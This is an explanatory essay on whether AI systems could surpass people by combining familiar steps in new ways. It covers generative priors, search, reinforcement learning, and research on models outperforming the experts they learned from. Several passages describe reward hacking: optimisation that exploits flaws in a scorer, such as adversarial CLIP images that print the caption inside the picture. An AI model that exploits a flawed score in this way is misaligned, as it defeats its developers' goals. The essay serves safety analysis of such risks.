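# Superhuman results from new combinations of familiar steps

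## What the claim says and where it comes from

A result has compositional novelty if it is new as a whole but combines only familiar components (ideas, skills, facts or reasoning steps). The notion matters in AI safety because an AI system that stays close to what people have written and done is less likely to exploit errors in the goals its developers gave it, but may for the same reason seem unable to surpass people. One answer is that such a system could still reach superhuman results (results that no person had reached, or that beat the best human performance on a task) by joining familiar steps in ways nobody has tried.

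### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting the numbers slightly so that the fragments that actually came next get a higher probability. To write with the model, a program picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A model trained only on prediction, with no training on rewards, is called a base model.

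Reinforcement learning is training that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high score. The score can come from a human rater, a second network that predicts human ratings, or a program that checks an answer. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, it is the technology behind AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and behind the newer "reasoning" language models. Its weakness is that it strengthens whatever scores well, including outputs that score well because of a flaw in the scoring. It can also erase good habits that the score doesn't measure. For example, if developers first train a Pac-Man player to imitate people who were always kind to the ghosts, and then continue with reinforcement learning on the game's points, the player will soon stop being kind to them.

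A generative prior is a model's learned estimate of how likely each possible output is, which developers use to keep a system close to human-like outputs. A base model can serve as one because it assigns a probability to any passage of text. The usual method rewards a high score and subtracts a penalty that grows as the system drifts from the prior. If p(x) is the prior probability of an output x, s(x) is its score and β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise is to produce x with probability proportional to p(x) · exp(s(x)/β). With a large β, the system behaves almost exactly like the prior. As β approaches zero, it comes to produce only the top-scoring output, however strange that output is. In between, an output that is a million times less likely than another under the prior needs a score about 14β higher to be produced equally often.

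### The dispute about faces

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI would probably be ruinous. Part of that argument is the thesis, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2009, that human value is fragile. If a description of what people want omits one ingredient, such as boredom, the best future by that description might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answered that one could call human faces fragile on the same grounds, because a face without a nose stops looking like a typical face. Yet systems that learn faces from photographs include the nose. She pointed to thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows computer-generated portraits of nonexistent people, almost none of them misshapen. In her view, people might omit boredom when writing down human values from memory,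 much as a child drawing a face from memory might omit the nose. If an AI learned her values as well as existing systems have learned faces, she thought it plausible that it would carry them out better than she does.

Her premise about faces has held up. *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces* (Ramaswamy and Chockler, 2026) reports that people are generally poor at telling synthetic faces from real ones.

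Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, was unmoved. On Twitter, he asked to be woken "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He granted that an AI can work out what a face is, but complained that if you ask it for the most face-like thing possible, it produces something not very human.

Soares and Grace had two different operations in mind. The website's portraits were samples from a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, which was paired with a discriminator that scores how real each picture looks. Soares was thinking of a search that keeps altering a picture to get the highest possible score from a network, and such searches tend to end in noise or nightmarish images. Several people objected that nobody produces faces this way, and that sampling from a generative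 model is not maximizing a score. One of them set all the generator's random inputs to zero, the most probable setting, and got an ordinary face. Defenders of Soares replied that people would still want a powerful AI to maximize, since someone who wants a really good essay will look for the one that scores highest on quality, not the most typical one.

In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) worked with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. When they adjusted pixels directly to raise the score, the result scored as a near-perfect match but looked to people like meaningless noise, much as Soares would expect. They then built the picture as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to the full 224 × 224, and adjusted all the layers together while randomly shifting the image and adding noise. After 100 steps, and without any training in image generation,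 this gave recognizable volcanoes and winter streets. So a fairly crude prior about how natural images are built was enough to make the same kind of search produce sensible pictures. They also had to lower the score of pictures that resembled printed text, because otherwise the search could raise the score by spelling out the caption inside the image.

Another possible response is to repair the scorer. Zack M. Davis, in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), returned to Grace's argument and agreed that learned models seldom leave out one essential thing. He warned that a function that judges natural inputs correctly almost every time is still unsafe as the target of an enormous search for unnatural ones. But he also described experiments by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained image classifiers to resist tampering and then looked for small changes that would still fool them.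 The changes they found also altered what human subjects reported seeing, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. This is decent evidence that better training can bring a scorer closer to human perception, though the experiments covered only pictures that people can check at a glance. Ronny Fernandez, who defended much of Grace's case, pointed out that people judge drawings of faces almost flawlessly but plans for the world much less well, so a flaw in what a model has learned about good plans could pass unnoticed.

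### Staying human-like and going further

The same exchange also produced an objection to keeping a prior and accepting the penalty for departing from it. One defender of Soares conceded that the penalty keeps images realistic but said that it does so by favoring typical images over good ones. This does little harm with faces, since a good face is also a typical one, but a plan for something no one has yet achieved is not typical of anything. Another participant argued that recreating samples from human data does not help a system improve on human performance, and that the methods that do help are reinforcement learning, which brings the old errors back, or joining several systems together by hand.

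The penalty in the formula above depends only on how improbable an output is under the prior. A brilliant idea and a clever exploit that are equally improbable get the same penalty, and if the flawed scorer also gives them the same score, the system has no basis for favoring the idea.

David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote in 2025 that the knowledge one can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science "is rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They want agents to move beyond human data by learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, describes the company's approach as reinforcement learning with no human data at all and presents strategies unlike human ones as the goal (*Partnering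 with Ineffable Intelligence*). This is an investor's account of an approach that may not work, and a safety argument based on human-likeness cannot cover systems built this way.

Others doubt that imitation imposes a ceiling. Tom Cunningham's *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) derived several ways that systems trained to predict what people would do could exceed the human level. Yudkowsky, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), argued that predicting a text can demand more intelligence than writing it did. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in a reply and raised a question that bears more directly on composition. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in working out what a person would say, or in the reasoning it predicts. He compared asking a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly with asking it to predict a person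 reasoning step by step about the outcome. Where the step-by-step version does better, the model has learned useful steps from people, and the steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when a person takes them.

If the ability works this way, the steps can come in an order that no person has used before. A cyclist who knows every street in a town can combine familiar turns into a route to the station that nobody has ridden and that is better than every route in use. The hope is that an AI system could do the same with lemmas, laboratory techniques or lines of code. Proposals for splitting a large task into small steps that a model can already handle, such as Christiano's iterated amplification, rely on the same idea.

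A language model's prior probability for a passage is the product of its probabilities for the successive pieces, so an argument of fifty steps, each of which the model would produce one time in ten, has a probability of one in 10^50. But any other particular argument of fifty such steps is just as improbable, and the prior penalizes an output only relative to others. If no step is more surprising than the steps in ordinary writing, the prior penalizes the whole argument about as much as ordinary writing of the same length, even if nobody has written it before.

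### Two senses of "in distribution"

The claim depends on what "familiar" means. Machine-learning researchers call something "in distribution" if similar examples occur often enough in a model's training data for the model to handle it reliably. For a system that works in steps, the term can describe the input to a step, meaning that the training data included many problems of that kind. It can also describe the choice made at that step, meaning that a person in the same position would probably have made a similar one.

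An input can be familiar even when the choice made in response is not, and the reverse is also possible. A chess program that learned from human games and searches millions of continuations before it moves may face a position from a common opening and play a move that hardly any human player would consider. In a bizarre position that no game has ever reached, the same program might recapture a piece, as anyone would.

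The distinction matters because familiar inputs are a reason to expect competence, but the safety argument needs human-like choices. The model is likely to be competent where it has had practice, while the safety argument rests on the idea that what people ordinarily do is unlikely to exploit a flaw in the goal. A system can lose that protection through selection even when every input is familiar. Suppose it drafts a hundred candidates at each step and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. No single choice is outlandish, since the model would do about that well one time in a hundred without selection. Over fifty steps, however, it would make choices that good every time only about once in 10^100 attempts. The sequence now reflects what the scorer ranks highly far more than the habits of the people in the training data, and the search has had fifty chances to find any flaws in the scorer.

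### Three kinds of creativity

In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three forms of creativity, combinational, exploratory and transformational, and holds that AI can model all of them. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, she explains combinational creativity as making unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity works inside what she calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thought such as chess, the sonnet or a chemical theory, and finds possibilities that the style already allowed. Players have made every possible move in noughts-and-crosses many times over, but the number of possible chess moves is astronomically large. Transformational creativity changes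 the space itself, so that someone can have a thought that was impossible under the old rules.

Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. The superhuman results discussed here, which no person had reached before, require ideas that are new in history.

A computer can keep pairing ideas forever, she wrote, but a valuable combination needs an intelligible link between its parts, which takes a rich store of knowledge and a way of judging links. Her best example in 2010 was JAPE, a program that made punning jokes by filling in templates from a network of more than 30,000 items. One of its jokes was "What do you call a depressed train? A low-comotive." She expected computer models to produce valuable new combinations only rarely. Language models have since greatly expanded the store of knowledge a program can draw on, so judging links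 is now the more interesting requirement.

Compositional novelty includes Boden's combinational creativity and much of her exploratory creativity, since a long chain of permitted moves is also a combination. Transformational creativity is harder to include, though the boundary is less firm than her names suggest. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Alan Bundy argued that above each conceptual space is another, made of the rules for changing the first. When rugby's governing body rewrites the laws of the game, it transforms the space in which players look for tactics, and it also explores a space of possible laws, guided by aims such as safety and a fast game. On that view, some transformations are combinations one level up. Bundy added that when a computer makes the transformation, a human programmer has usually built the upper space beforehand, and so has done the difficult part.

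### What has to be true

Compositional novelty offers a way past the dilemma only if three claims hold. First, there must be enough valuable, untried combinations of familiar components to matter. Second, AI models must be able to find those combinations among the worthless ones and carry them out coherently. Third, the safety of the parts must carry over to the whole, which isn't guaranteed, since two medicines that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The claims are independent enough that evidence for one provides little support for the others. A system that proves new theorems using textbook steps would support the first two claims but provide little evidence for the third.

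## How many combinations there are and how the good ones are found

A language model's probability for a passage is the product of its probabilities for the successive fragments, so almost every long passage has a tiny probability, whether it is brilliant, dull or wrong. For example, if each fragment in a 300-fragment passage (a little over 200 English words) had a probability of 0.3, no single choice would be surprising, but the probability of the whole passage would be 0.3^300, or about 10^-157.

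There are roughly 10^157 ordinary passages of that length, all about equally improbable, so any one a model writes will be very improbable. This is no more remarkable than shuffling a pack of cards and getting an order that had a chance of about one in 8 × 10^67, as every order does.

Among passages of the same length, a very low probability can be a sign of strange text. If the typical choice in a 300-fragment passage had a probability of 0.03, the whole passage would have a probability near 10^-457, making it 10^300 times less likely than the ordinary passage, and a reader would probably notice something odd about the vocabulary or the subject. Probability does not reliably indicate quality, however. A sentence that keeps repeating soon becomes very probable because each repetition is easy to predict, and a correct proof may differ from a worthless one by a single minus sign that hardly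 changes the total probability.

About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had written a thousand such passages a day for a century, they would have produced fewer than 4 × 10^18, a negligible share of 10^157. What a model writes is therefore almost certainly new as a sequence of words, unless it has memorized the passage or is writing something very formulaic. But most of it expresses old ideas in new words, so it is more useful to count ideas.

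### Counting ideas

Ten thousand ideas can form 49,995,000 pairs and about 1.67 × 10^11 triples. A person who spent one minute on each combination, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 400 years for the pairs and about 1.4 million years for the triples. The numbers grow even faster if order matters, as it does in an argument. A chain of ten steps, each chosen from 10,000 possibilities, can take 10^40 forms.

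The economist Martin Weitzman built a model of economic growth on this arithmetic in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). In his model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones, and each success can be used in further combinations. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example in which 1% of all pairs prove useful. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untried, and these yield another 61. Under the same rule, the stock then grows from 210 to 319, 607, 1,939 and almost 19,000. The growth looks exponential for a few rounds and then becomes much faster.

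An economy that could test every pair would grow that way. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating new ideas than in "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". Someone has to build each crossed device, or grow each crossed plant, and test whether it is any good.

How much one gains by testing more combinations depends on how value is distributed among them. When Paul Romer, another economist, was presenting such counts at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones (2022) tells the story in *Recipes and Economic Growth* and models the objection mathematically. He treats each combination as a random draw from a distribution of values and asks how good the best of K draws will be. If the values follow an exponential distribution, in which each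 further unit of value makes a combination rarer by the same factor, the best one improves only with the logarithm of K. If the average combination is worth 1, the best of the 50 million pairs should be worth about 18 and the best of the 167 billion triples about 26, so testing more than 3,000 times as many combinations improves the best one by less than half.

The answer is very different if outstanding combinations are less rare. Under a Pareto distribution, the usual model for city sizes and fortunes, the best value grows as a power of K. With an exponent of 2, moving from pairs to triples would multiply the best value by about 58. Nobody knows which distribution describes ideas in general, so a huge number of combinations isn't enough evidence that huge discoveries are waiting among them. Jones does show that thin-tailed values can sustain exponential growth, but only if researchers keep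 evaluating all the subsets of an exponentially growing list of ingredients. Each added ingredient doubles the number of subsets.

His model also makes two simplifying assumptions that matter for AI. It assumes that the draws are independent, so a searcher learns nothing about one combination from trying a similar one, and that whoever evaluates a combination learns its true value.

### Choosing among them

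People who are good at inventing things don't combine ideas at random. In *L'Invention Mathématique*, Poincaré wrote that mathematical creation isn't just making new combinations of known things, since anyone could do that and most of the results would be of no interest. "Invention is discernment, choice," he wrote. He thought the most fruitful combinations often join fields that are far apart, although most such combinations are sterile.

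Poincaré's own best example was a pairing of that kind. He had been working on a class of functions that he later named Fuchsian. As he stepped onto an omnibus in Coutances, Normandy, he realized that the transformations he had used to define them were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt perfectly certain, carried on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

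Poincaré supposed that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations blindly, and that a sense of mathematical beauty, which he called a "delicate sieve", lets only the harmonious ones through to consciousness. But he saw that the unconscious can't form every combination, and that a small random sample would probably miss the good ones. So he proposed that the days of apparently fruitless conscious work beforehand set only the relevant ideas in motion. In modern terms, this gives the process a good generator as well as a good critic.

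He admitted that the sieve let through some false inspirations. They came with the same feeling of certainty as the true ones, and he noticed that they would nearly always have been elegant had they been true.

When few candidates in a large search are valuable, even a critic (a person or program that judges candidates) that rarely errs can pass far more bad ones than good ones. Suppose that 50 of the 50 million pairs are valuable, and that a critic recognizes 90% of the valuable pairs and wrongly passes only 1% of the rest. That critic would be excellent by most standards, but it would pass 45 good pairs and about 500,000 bad ones. An expert who spent an hour on each would need about 250 working years to check them all. For half of the passed pairs to be good, the critic would have to wrongly pass fewer than one bad pair in a million.

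Repeating the check helps if the errors are independent. Three independent critics of this quality, used in sequence, would leave about 36 good pairs and 50 bad ones. But a second call to the same model is hardly independent, because the model is likely to miss a well-hidden gap in an argument for the same reason it did the first time. Better proposals can help more. If a knowledgeable generator cut the 50 million pairs to 5,000 but kept only half of the valuable ones, the original critic would return about 22 good pairs and 50 bad ones, with 10,000 times fewer pairs to check.

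Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model this use of AI, in which researchers choose which hypotheses to test using better predictions of success instead of theory or intuition. They give conditions under which this makes success more likely and the search shorter. They also warn that the gains may not appear without heavy investment in testing capacity, the same limit Weitzman described.

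Google DeepMind's results in mathematics fall between these cases. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI research agent 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a website listed as open. The agent's verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, passed 212 answers. Human mathematicians could reach a definite verdict on 200 of them, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. A yield of 13 in 200 is far better than 45 in 500,000, largely because a question that a good mathematician thought worth asking is a better starting point than a random pair of ideas. OpenAI reports a plausible explanation for the flawed answers from Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who says that AI can produce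 arguments that look polished while hiding the weak step.

Mathematics has a way to stop this. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and a small trusted program verifies every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test in which a second program, Comparator, accepts an answer only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture, or its negation, and assumes nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms. Its rate of false acceptance is as close to zero as software gets. For other problems, the answer is an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to test. With either kind of check, a system can generate millions of bad candidates without anyone having to read them.

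Superhuman results from recombination should therefore come first where checking is exact, and so far they have. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI announced results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean certificates. About half of the 722 manuscripts in another release were unverified on the day they appeared, so manuscripts were already being produced faster than they were being checked.

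An exact check doesn't improve the candidates, however. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 hard Erdős problems and $300 for each attempt. One system solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none. An exact check also doesn't show whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Fifty of the 63 correct answers in DeepMind's study were valid proofs of a misreading, and Lean would have accepted a formal version of each.

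### The daydreaming loop

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen proposed that AI systems should search for combinations all the time, even when no one has asked a question. Branwen compared this to the human mind at rest, which now and then turns up a pun, an old worry or, very rarely, a brilliant idea unrelated to the task at hand.

A program picks two concepts at random from a database and prompts a language model to find a deep, non-obvious connection between them, such as an abstract similarity, a problem that both solve in different fields, or a revealing tension. A second call prompts the model to act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. If the scores are high enough, the program stores the result in the database as a new concept, and then it picks another two.

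Storing the survivors produces the same feedback as in Weitzman's model, since every new entry can pair with all the others. It also means the loop seldom needs to draw three concepts at once. If A and B make an interesting pair, the program stores the combination and can later draw it with C. It misses triples in which no two members are interesting without the third, but Branwen suspects these are too sparse to be worth searching for.

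Almost every draw is wasted, and Branwen calls the expense a "daydreaming tax". Based on the human case, Branwen guesses that it could be up to about 20 times the cost of ordinary use. Restricting the draws to subjects close to the user's interests would save money, but the valuable links may be the far-fetched ones. Few customers would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight, so Branwen expects the buyers to be researchers, autonomous agents and AI developers who want new training data.

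Expert checking may cost more than generation. At an assumed two cents per pair, one pass through the 50 million pairs costs $1 million. If the critic makes the errors assumed above and an expert charges $100 to check each pair the critic accepts, checking costs $50 million.

Skipping the expert is worse, because the database would then hold the 10,000 original concepts, 45 good new ones and 500,000 bad ones. In the next round, only about one random pair in 2,600 would contain no junk. The feedback that makes good ideas multiply in Weitzman's model also multiplies mistakes. Branwen asked whether outside judges should review results before the program saves them, because a system that searches for whatever its own critic likes is "dangerously self-adversarial".

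The essay began with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's question of why language models, which know so much, had never made a major discovery. Branwen suggested that, unlike people, they can't keep learning and don't think in the background. AI has since contributed to major discoveries. Adamczewski and Bloom list an AI disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 and, two months later, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that a mathematician found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

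Neither result came from random pairing. Both answered famous questions that mathematicians had posed decades earlier, so discovery evidently did not require background daydreaming. The loop may still help with noticing connections that nobody thought to ask about, a use that neither result tested. There the critic has no conjecture to check against and has to judge what is interesting, a judgment that is much harder to make exact.

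### Sampling, searching and training

Developers can do better than drawing at random and filtering. They can draw several answers and keep the best, search through partial answers, or train the model on the scores. All three methods favor high-scoring outputs, but they differ in how far they can move a system from its base model, and so in how much protection the generative prior still gives.

The simplest search method is best-of-n sampling. The program draws n complete answers from the model, scores each and returns the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this leaves the model unchanged. It also limits how strange the results can be. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n drafts, so its probability can rise at most n-fold. If the base model would produce a bizarre exploit once in a billion attempts, a best-of-1,000 system will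 produce it at most once in a million.

Best-of-n sampling often returns an exploit when the exploit is common. If one draft in a thousand contains an exploit that gets the top score, best-of-1,000 will return it about 63% of the time.

Researchers measure the overall drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new system's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become than under the base model. Many papers stated that the divergence for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The better answer can at most double in probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows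 without limit as n increases. For 100 drafts the formula gives about 3.6, which corresponds to a typical output becoming about 37 times likelier. That is a small shift for a passage whose original probability was 10^-157.

The small shift also limits the method. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps in a row, and the model would choose each one only one time in ten. Sampling complete answers would take about 10^20 attempts on average to find that solution. A tree search instead scores partial answers and extends the promising ones. If its scorer can reliably recognize a good step, the search can draft ten candidates at each stage, keep the best, and get most of the way to such a solution with about 200 drafted steps. Fuller versions keep several branches and go back when one fails, which protects against an early mistake.

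Selecting at every step produces this efficiency, but it also makes the drift multiply. As in the previous section's example of repeated drafting, twenty rounds of best-of-ten can make an output up to 10^20 times more likely. Beirami and colleagues note that selecting block by block generally achieves a similar balance between score and drift with a tenth as many drafts. A developer can use that saving to do the same job with less computation, or to move much further from the base model. A tree search also needs a critic that can judge unfinished work, and such judgments are difficult. Lean can check that each step so far is valid, but not whether the steps are leading towards a proof.

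Reinforcement learning trains the model itself to favor high-scoring outputs. With a penalty for drift, the ideal result is the formula in the previous section, which has no fixed ceiling like best-of-n's factor of n. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, compared this ideal with best-of-n for long outputs, assuming that the score is a sum of local scores along the text. The two methods converge in drift per fragment only if the number of drafts grows exponentially with length. If the allowed drift is 0.1 units of KL divergence per fragment, a passage of 300 fragments needs e^30 drafts, or about ten trillion. Reinforcement learning can therefore reach outputs that are impractical to find by sampling, including both excellent ones and ones that exploit a fault in the score.

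Actual training only approximates the ideal, and Beirami and colleagues cite several experiments in which best-of-n gave a better score for the same drift. Reinforcement learning remains attractive because it needs extra computation mainly during training, while best-of-n generates n drafts for every question. But a developer who distrusts the scorer can switch off best-of-n or a tree search and have the original model back. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so the new behavior carries over to tasks that the scorer never covered.

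## How a model trained on many people can outperform each of them

Search and reinforcement learning can take a system past human performance, but both can also pull it away from its generative prior. A language model trained only to imitate people sometimes outperforms individual people too, because it learns from many people whose strengths and mistakes differ.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave this effect its name and a definition. Suppose that k experts answer questions and a model learns to predict their answers. A scoring rule assigns a reward to each answer, and R(f) stands for the average reward that an answerer f earns on a set of test questions. The model m achieves transcendence if

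R(m) > max { R(f₁), R(f₂), …, R(fₖ) }.

A model transcends its experts if its average score on the whole test is higher than that of the best single expert. It can do this without being the best at any part of the test. On a test that is half law and half chemistry, a lawyer who gets all the law right and all the chemistry wrong scores 50%, and so does a chemist with the opposite results. A model that gets 60% in each half transcends both, though it scores lower than the lawyer on law and lower than the chemist on chemistry.

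In the simplest case, where every expert contributes equally to every question, a model that imitates the experts perfectly can't outperform all of them. Its probabilities are the average of theirs, and so is its expected score. If the experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model's expected score is 60%. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a model never beats the best expert, even with unlimited data, as long as it samples answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned.

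Lowering the temperature changes this. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a program favors a model's more likely outputs when it picks one. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the first comes up half the time at a temperature of 1, about 66% of the time at 0.5, and more than 99% of the time at 0.1. Near zero, the program almost always outputs the answer that the experts gave most often, which amounts to a vote.

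### Outvoting mistakes

Suppose three people each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such people, the majority is right about 92% of the time.

A model can outperform a person even if it is trained only on that person. If a chess player finds the best move 60% of the time in any position and otherwise moves at random, the best move is the most likely one in every position. A model that imitates the player at low temperature will therefore play it almost every time.

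Chess was the first test. Zhang and colleagues took about a billion games that people had played on Lichess in 2023 and trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others on games by players rated up to 1300 and 1500. None received the rules or a view of the board, and a network lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three different strengths.

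At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, but the network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because the stronger players' games were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500-rated player who blunders a lot, but a 1500-rated player isn't just a 2000-rated player who blunders a lot. Moves in common positions did vary less as the cap rose. But the results would also fit a limit on how much such a small network can learn from written moves, since neither successful network got much past 1500.

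The gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, probably those where many players go wrong. The network can't simply have counted how often players chose each move in those positions, because most middlegame positions occurred only once in the data. It had to use similar positions to estimate what players would do. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

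### Following the right expert and joining what experts know

A year later, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished three ways a model can outperform each of the experts it learned from. Skill denoising is the voting effect. Skill selection means giving the answer of the expert who knows the subject, and skill generalization means combining facts that are known to different experts but not all known to any one of them.

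They tested all three on a made-up world, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. They took the structure of a real database, with about 25,000 entities linked by 54,500 facts, and had a language model invent new names for everything. Simulated experts, each with a different mixture of true and false beliefs, then wrote short paragraphs containing sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The researchers trained GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and had it complete sentences with the final name missing.

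In the denoising test, 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of zero, the model gives its most likely answer, which works like a vote among the experts. The right answer can win with far less than half the votes because the wrong answers are scattered. If about 20 experts give the right name and the other 80 spread evenly over ten wrong ones, each wrong name gets about eight votes.

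Selection can work even when most people are wrong about a subject in the same way, provided that those people write about it less. Abreu and colleagues proved that for selection to work with two experts, the one who does better on a question must also be more likely to have written about it, averaged over the test questions. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's, so that each scores 50% overall. If each wrote 80% of the texts in their own field, a model that imitates the texts faithfully is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. It beats both without lowering the temperature, because the experts no longer contribute equally to every question. If each had written only 20% of the texts in their own field, the model would score 26%.

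In the experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular areas. With enough experts, GPT-2 became almost perfectly accurate, and it did better the more closely the experts stuck to what they knew. But the researchers tested only experts who did so fairly closely, and people on the internet may stray further from what they know. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* gives astrology as a subject where the people who write the most know the least. When its author, Tom Cunningham, asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of people born under Virgo, it listed them matter-of-factly.

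Generalization matters most for compositional novelty, because no one already knows the answer. If one expert knows who wrote a certain film and another knows which award that writer won, neither can say which award the film's writer won. To test this case, Abreu and colleagues used a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. They trained it on the single facts and, to teach it the form of the question, on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew. Then they asked it 65,000 two-step questions that no expert could answer.

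The model got 34% right. Ignoring the first fact and always giving the most common answer to the second would get about 20%, so the model was combining some facts, but not many. Rewording the paragraphs about single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate name before answering raised it to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down the name turns generalization into selection, because some expert knew the answer to each step. Of these experiments, this one most directly supports the idea that familiar steps can lead to an answer nobody had. But the model still got many answers wrong, although it recalled single facts almost perfectly. Other tests of two-step reasoning have found similar gaps.

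They also explain why a model might join facts at all. A learner can memorize each two-step answer separately, or it can memorize only the single facts and a rule for chaining them. Chaining is simpler when the two-step answers in training outnumber the single facts by enough that storing the extra answers would take more space than storing the rule, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. By that reasoning, a model trained on 80,000 two-step facts and 54,500 single ones should have learned to chain reliably unless the rule took as much space as about 25,000 facts. The score of 34% suggests that real networks have only a weak tendency toward simple solutions.

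### What pooling cannot reach

Voting fails when people make the same mistakes. Suppose a common misconception affects 10% of a set of yes-or-no questions. Each person has a 40% chance of getting each of those right and a 90% chance of getting each of the others right, so one person scores 85% on average. A majority vote of a very large crowd scores about 90%, because it gets nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, and adding more people won't help. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result that, as voters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which each voter's chance of being right is below one half.

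A majority vote can even be less accurate than its average voter. If three people are each right 60% of the time, and whenever one is wrong exactly one other is wrong too, then two of them are wrong on 60% of the questions and the majority is right on only 40%. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) includes a proof that a majority's error rate is at most twice the average voter's.

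Recent measurements show that votes from different language models can be highly correlated. If the correlation between voters is γ, the average of n votes has the same variance as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent votes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, which makes 30 answers equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Using more accurate models may not fix this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they share more of their errors.

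These studies pooled models rather than people, so they are indirect evidence about a language model that learns to imitate many people. Similar training text is one likely cause of the models' shared errors, but mistakes in the answer key would also make the models appear to share errors.

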